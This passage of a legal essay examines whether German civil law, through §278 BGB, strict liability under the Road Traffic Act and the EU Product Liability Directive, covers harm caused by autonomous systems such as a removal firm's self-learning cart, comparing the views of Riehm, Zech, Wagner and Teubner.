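A customer deciding whether to sue is in a much stronger position if a court has already adopted the analogy than if a court merely could. On the view that Wendehorst described as probably prevailing in 2020, the careful bank wins. Anyone who says that existing law already protects the bank's customer is therefore predicting that the courts will side with critics of that view. The weaker version of Riehm's thesis, that the liability of people and firms can be made to cover the harm, doesn't depend on this prediction, because the legislature could amend §278 if the courts refused the analogy. But the prediction has to be right for the BGB to stay as it is, as the stronger version claims it can, wherever a careful firm's machine fails to do what a careful employee would have done.

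## Strict liability and the claim that ordinary rules suffice

Even with the analogy to §278, a careful removal firm owes the passer-by nothing. If it were strictly liable for its cart, it would have to compensate both the passer-by and the customer. German law already makes the keepers of some dangerous things strictly liable.

### Cars, pets and an airship

Car keepers are strictly liable under §7 of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG), including for damage to property. The main exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event from outside. A software error is not such an event, so the keeper of a self-driving car pays even if nobody can explain why it swerved. In return, the Act caps the liability. The usual limits per accident are five million euros for death and injury and one million for property, and both double if an automated driving function caused the harm.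 Keepers must also have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

The cart may be a motor vehicle, since the Act covers land vehicles that move by machine power without rails. But §8 exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h. Since 2021, the exemption has not covered vehicles driving themselves with an autonomous driving function, which the Act defines as requiring particular technical equipment. A walking-pace cart without that equipment remains exempt, so the passer-by's claim may depend on the cart's technical specification.

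§833 is stricter on keepers of pets than on keepers of working animals, who can avoid liability by proving due care. Mayrhofer calls the danger from pets "unnecessary", which helps explain the difference. If courts applied §833 to machines, the owner of Riehm's robot mower would be treated like a pet owner and would have to pay for the neighbour's injured animal. The removal firm's cart would be treated like a working animal, so the careful firm would again owe the passer-by nothing.

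In any case, German courts do not extend strict liability by analogy. In 1912 the Reichsgericht, then the highest civil court, refused to apply the strict liability of railways to airships, in a case where a storm had torn a Zeppelin from its moorings and a spectator was injured. The legislature introduced strict liability for aircraft ten years later. In 1971 the Federal Court of Justice likewise refused to extend the strict liability for gas and electricity lines to a burst water main, and the legislature again changed the statute afterwards.

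A general strict liability for AI would need a statute, because courts can extend a rule by analogy only to fill an unintended gap. A statute that lists exceptions to the fault principle one by one suggests that the legislature left out the rest on purpose. A court that extended §7 to slow carts would also have to invent a cap on liability, and it could not order every firm with a cart to buy insurance. Mayrhofer defends listing each strict liability separately and rejects a general clause.

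### Whether Riehm wants such a statute

Riehm and Meier's yearbook article appears to support strict liability for those who use or operate autonomous systems. Zech (2020), in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, lists it among the works that do so. This is consistent with the operator liability that Riehm proposes in the Aviso article, but it leaves open who should introduce such liability. In tort, only the legislature can do so, given how German courts treat strict liability.

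At least outside contract, this supports only the weaker version of Riehm's thesis, since someone who thought the BGB already covered everything would have no reason to ask for a new strict liability rule. The works on Zech's list may differ on how far such a rule should extend. Covering every robot mower would be a much larger change than covering only heavy machines in public places, but both would require legislation.

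There is no good evidence that Riehm changed position after 2014. *Liability for Autonomous Systems* (Borges 2022) cites his 2014 article, "Von Drohnen, Google-Cars und Software-Agenten" ("On drones, Google cars and software agents"), specifically on autonomous driving. The keeper of a motor vehicle is strictly liable anyway, so a view about cars in 2014 is easy to reconcile with a call for operator liability in 2019.

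Brenner's Passau dissertation, *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter* (2025), which Riehm supervised, also finds a limit to fault-based liability. It concludes that manufacturers are not liable under §823(1) for the risk that arises from autonomy itself, though they may be liable under the Product Liability Act. This conclusion is at least compatible with Riehm's own account of the gap, though his supervision does not establish that he shares it.

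### Why a careful operator should pay

Riehm justifies making a careful operator pay on grounds of fairness, while Zech argues that strict liability steers the use of a technology whose risks are still poorly known. Like Riehm, Zech regards even learning systems as tools, not independent actors.

Fault-based liability gives a firm a reason to take the precautions a court would require, but not to consider whether using the machine is worth the harm that remains. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution the cart still has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident like the one with the piano. The expected loss is 1% of 28,000 euros, or 280 euros a year. If other people bear that loss, the firm will use the cart even if it saves only 100 euros a year compared with a porter who never has accidents. If the firm bears the loss, that cart leaves it 180 euros a year worse off, so it will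 keep the porter or look for a safer model. It will still use a cart that saves 5,000 euros a year and pay for the accidents.

Under fault-based liability, judges have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they usually know less about a new technology than the people who develop it. They also decide after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious. Strict liability leaves that decision to developers and users, who lose money if they get it wrong. Victims can do little to protect themselves against machines they do not understand and cannot avoid. Zech compares this with early industrialisation, when fault-based liability may have promoted technology at the expense of the people it injured.

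Some economists object that if nobody can foresee a risk, making someone pay for it cannot change anyone's behaviour. Zech replies that developers and users of a new technology can at least recognise that it may bring new risks, and that ignorance is a matter of degree. This reply is persuasive when the decision is whether to use a learning cart on a busy pavement at all. It is less persuasive when the decision is which precautions to take, because a firm that knows only that something may go wrong does not know what to fix. But Riehm's reason is fairness to the victim, which does not depend on incentives, so it would hold even if the economists were right.

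A more common worry is that strict liability deters innovation. Riehm shares the underlying concern, as the mower example shows, but strict liability doesn't forbid anything. Zech points out that without it, a state that knows too little about a risk might have to ban the technology. To keep the cost predictable, Zech wants clear conditions for liability and caps that make the risk insurable. Compulsory insurance or proof of funds would also prevent a firm from operating its carts through a company with no assets.

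It is less clear who should be strictly liable. Borges would include the operator, and the manufacturer if it plays the central role in controlling the risk instead of the operator. The removal firm decides where the cart goes and the manufacturer decides how it learns, so the parties could argue at length about whose role is central. Zech thinks that contracts between manufacturers and users pass the incentives on in any case, since a removal firm that has to pay for accidents will pay less for a cart that causes them. The victim then has a simple claim against the operator, and the two firms can settle between themselves how to share the cost.

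### When the cause is somewhere in a network

Even strict liability requires the victim to show what caused the harm. If the cart swerved because another firm's sensors sent it false data, the victim can easily find the removal firm but not the sensor firm. Zech fears that a careless data supplier would then have little reason to improve. Wendehorst also thinks the possible gaps in non-contractual liability arise mainly from networked devices and the difficulty of finding the cause, along with the legal classification of updates and new kinds of harm, such as harm to privacy.

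Zech suggests discussing an accident insurance scheme, modelled on the one for workplace accidents, for a future in which nobody can avoid such systems. Victims would only have to show that a system of the insured type was an essential condition of the harm. Manufacturers and professional operators would pay contributions according to risk, and the insurer could recover money from those who had broken their duties. People and firms would still pay, but victims would no longer need to identify a liable party. Riehm's thesis would not describe this arrangement well, because insurance would have replaced ordinary civil liability.

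### Wagner and Teubner

Gerhard Wagner, a tort scholar at Humboldt University in Berlin, sees less need for legislation than Zech does. Wagner holds that general tort law is neutral between technologies and that courts can adapt it to new ones. There is good evidence for this, since courts developed the manufacturer's duties, and shifted the burden of proof in the fowl pest case, without waiting for the legislature. Zech agrees that in the short term courts can respond to AI by adjusting duties of care and rules of proof. Zech's argument that strict liability draws on private knowledge of risks also comes partly from a 1999 article by Wagner, so the two disagree more about how urgently Germany needs new rules than about how liability works.

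But however flexible the courts are, they must still find that someone breached a duty. They could demand so much care that hardly any operator would meet the standard, which would approach strict liability. Zech objects that judges would then be making a decision that belongs to the legislature, and that firms could not know in advance what courts would demand. The objection is serious, because operators would bear nearly the same burden as under a strict liability statute, but without a cap. If courts stop short of that, Wagner may be right about most cases, but a liability gap remains where nobody was at fault.

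Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, thinks existing doctrine leaves a responsibility gap that grows as software acts more independently. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, Beckers and Teubner criticise fault-based, strict and product liability and propose three other regimes. Operators would be liable for individual software agents much as they are for human assistants. The enterprise would be liable where people and machines act so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions. A fund would pay for harm caused by networks of machines.

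Teubner objects that strict liability was made for dangerous objects, whereas the risk of an autonomous agent lies in its wrong decisions. If a firm's autonomous cart swerves to avoid a child and hits a passer-by, strict liability would make the firm pay even if the cart's decision was right. Under Teubner's rule for individual agents, the firm would owe nothing in that case. If the cart swerved for no reason, the firm would have to pay under both rules.

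Teubner is right that fault-based liability leaves a growing gap, but this does not show that the machine needs a legal status. Auer calls software agents with legal capacity a "refreshing anachronism" in a reply to Teubner and accuses him of false anthropomorphism. That objection concerns the legal status and does not help the victim. It matters more to the victim that Riehm's strict liability and Teubner's assistant liability both make the operator liable. A legislature can impose either without deciding what a software agent is.

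### What the European Union proposed

The European Parliament's draft regulation of 2020 came close to what Riehm wants. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to two million euros for death and injury and one million for property damage and some economic losses. Operators of other systems would have been liable for presumed fault.

The Commission was more cautious. Its 2022 draft AI Liability Directive kept fault-based liability and only made it easier to prove. Besides the disclosure of evidence and the presumed breach of duty, the draft would have let courts presume under certain conditions that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The careful removal firm would still have owed the passer-by nothing, because it was not at fault. The Commission would have reviewed the case for strict liability and compulsory insurance five years later.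 It withdrew the draft in 2025, so national law still governs operators' liability.

The other 2022 proposal became law as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products, including the cart the removal firm already owns. Germany is implementing the directive through a new Product Liability Act to replace the 1989 act. The justice ministry published a draft in September 2025, and the cabinet approved a bill that December. Claimants need the new act because a directive does not directly impose duties on private firms. If it came late, German courts would have to interpret the 1989 act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allowed.

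The directive expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lerch, formerly of Saarland University's Institute for Legal Informatics, calls this the proposal's most eye-catching novelty but an "unspectacular" one, since most lawyers already accepted that software is a product. The rules on evidence will probably matter more to victims.

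### The passer-by's claim under the new directive

Suppose the firm buys a new model of the cart in 2027 and the cart swerves in the same way. Once the passer-by presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This duty applies to the defendant, so it does not cover records that only the removal firm holds.

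The passer-by still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence, the product breached mandatory safety requirements, or an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. A cart that veers across the pavement with the correct destination entered may well be such a malfunction. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes causation. The court can presume the defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the passer-by shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

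The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless a member state excludes this defence. If it does neither, it owes the passer-by 20,000 euros, even if it was as careful as the firm. For the victim, this closes much of the gap that §823 leaves.

The directive also helps the neighbour in Riehm's example of the mower that became dangerous only after the sale. Courts must now consider a product's ability to keep learning when they assess its safety, and according to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The manufacturer also cannot defend itself on the ground that a software defect arose after the sale if it still controlled the software. Brenner reads the directive as creating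 a duty under product liability law to supply updates.

An operator can become liable as a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Mayrhofer discussed whether users who train a system count as its manufacturers under the old act. The removal firm would probably not qualify, because it only lets the cart learn from ordinary jobs, as the designers intended. A firm that retrained the cart to take corners faster might qualify.

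### What is left to the BGB

The directive covers death, injury to body or health (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Only natural persons can claim, and property or data used for professional purposes is largely excluded. The piano is covered if it stood in the customer's living room, but not if it belonged to a concert hall, which would have to rely on its contract or on §823. The defective product itself is not covered either, so the removal firm cannot use the directive to recover the price of the cart.

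The directive also does not cover financial loss without injury, property damage or loss of data. It therefore does not help the bank's customer whom the software wrongly turned down, or buyers who lose their bargain when an online retailer refuses to honour its algorithm's discounts. Those cases still depend on contract law, including the disputed analogy to §278. A breach of privacy or an act of discrimination also does not give rise to a claim under the directive on its own.

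Finally, the product may have had no defect. Suppose a child runs in front of the new cart, and the cart swerves as well as any machine or porter could, but hits the passer-by. The manufacturer owes nothing because the cart has no defect, and the firm owes nothing under §823 because it was careful. If a car did the same on the road, its keeper would have to pay under §7 StVG, which applies however well the car performed. The firm would owe the passer-by the 20,000 euros only if the German legislature enacted a similar rule for carts, which the directive does not require.
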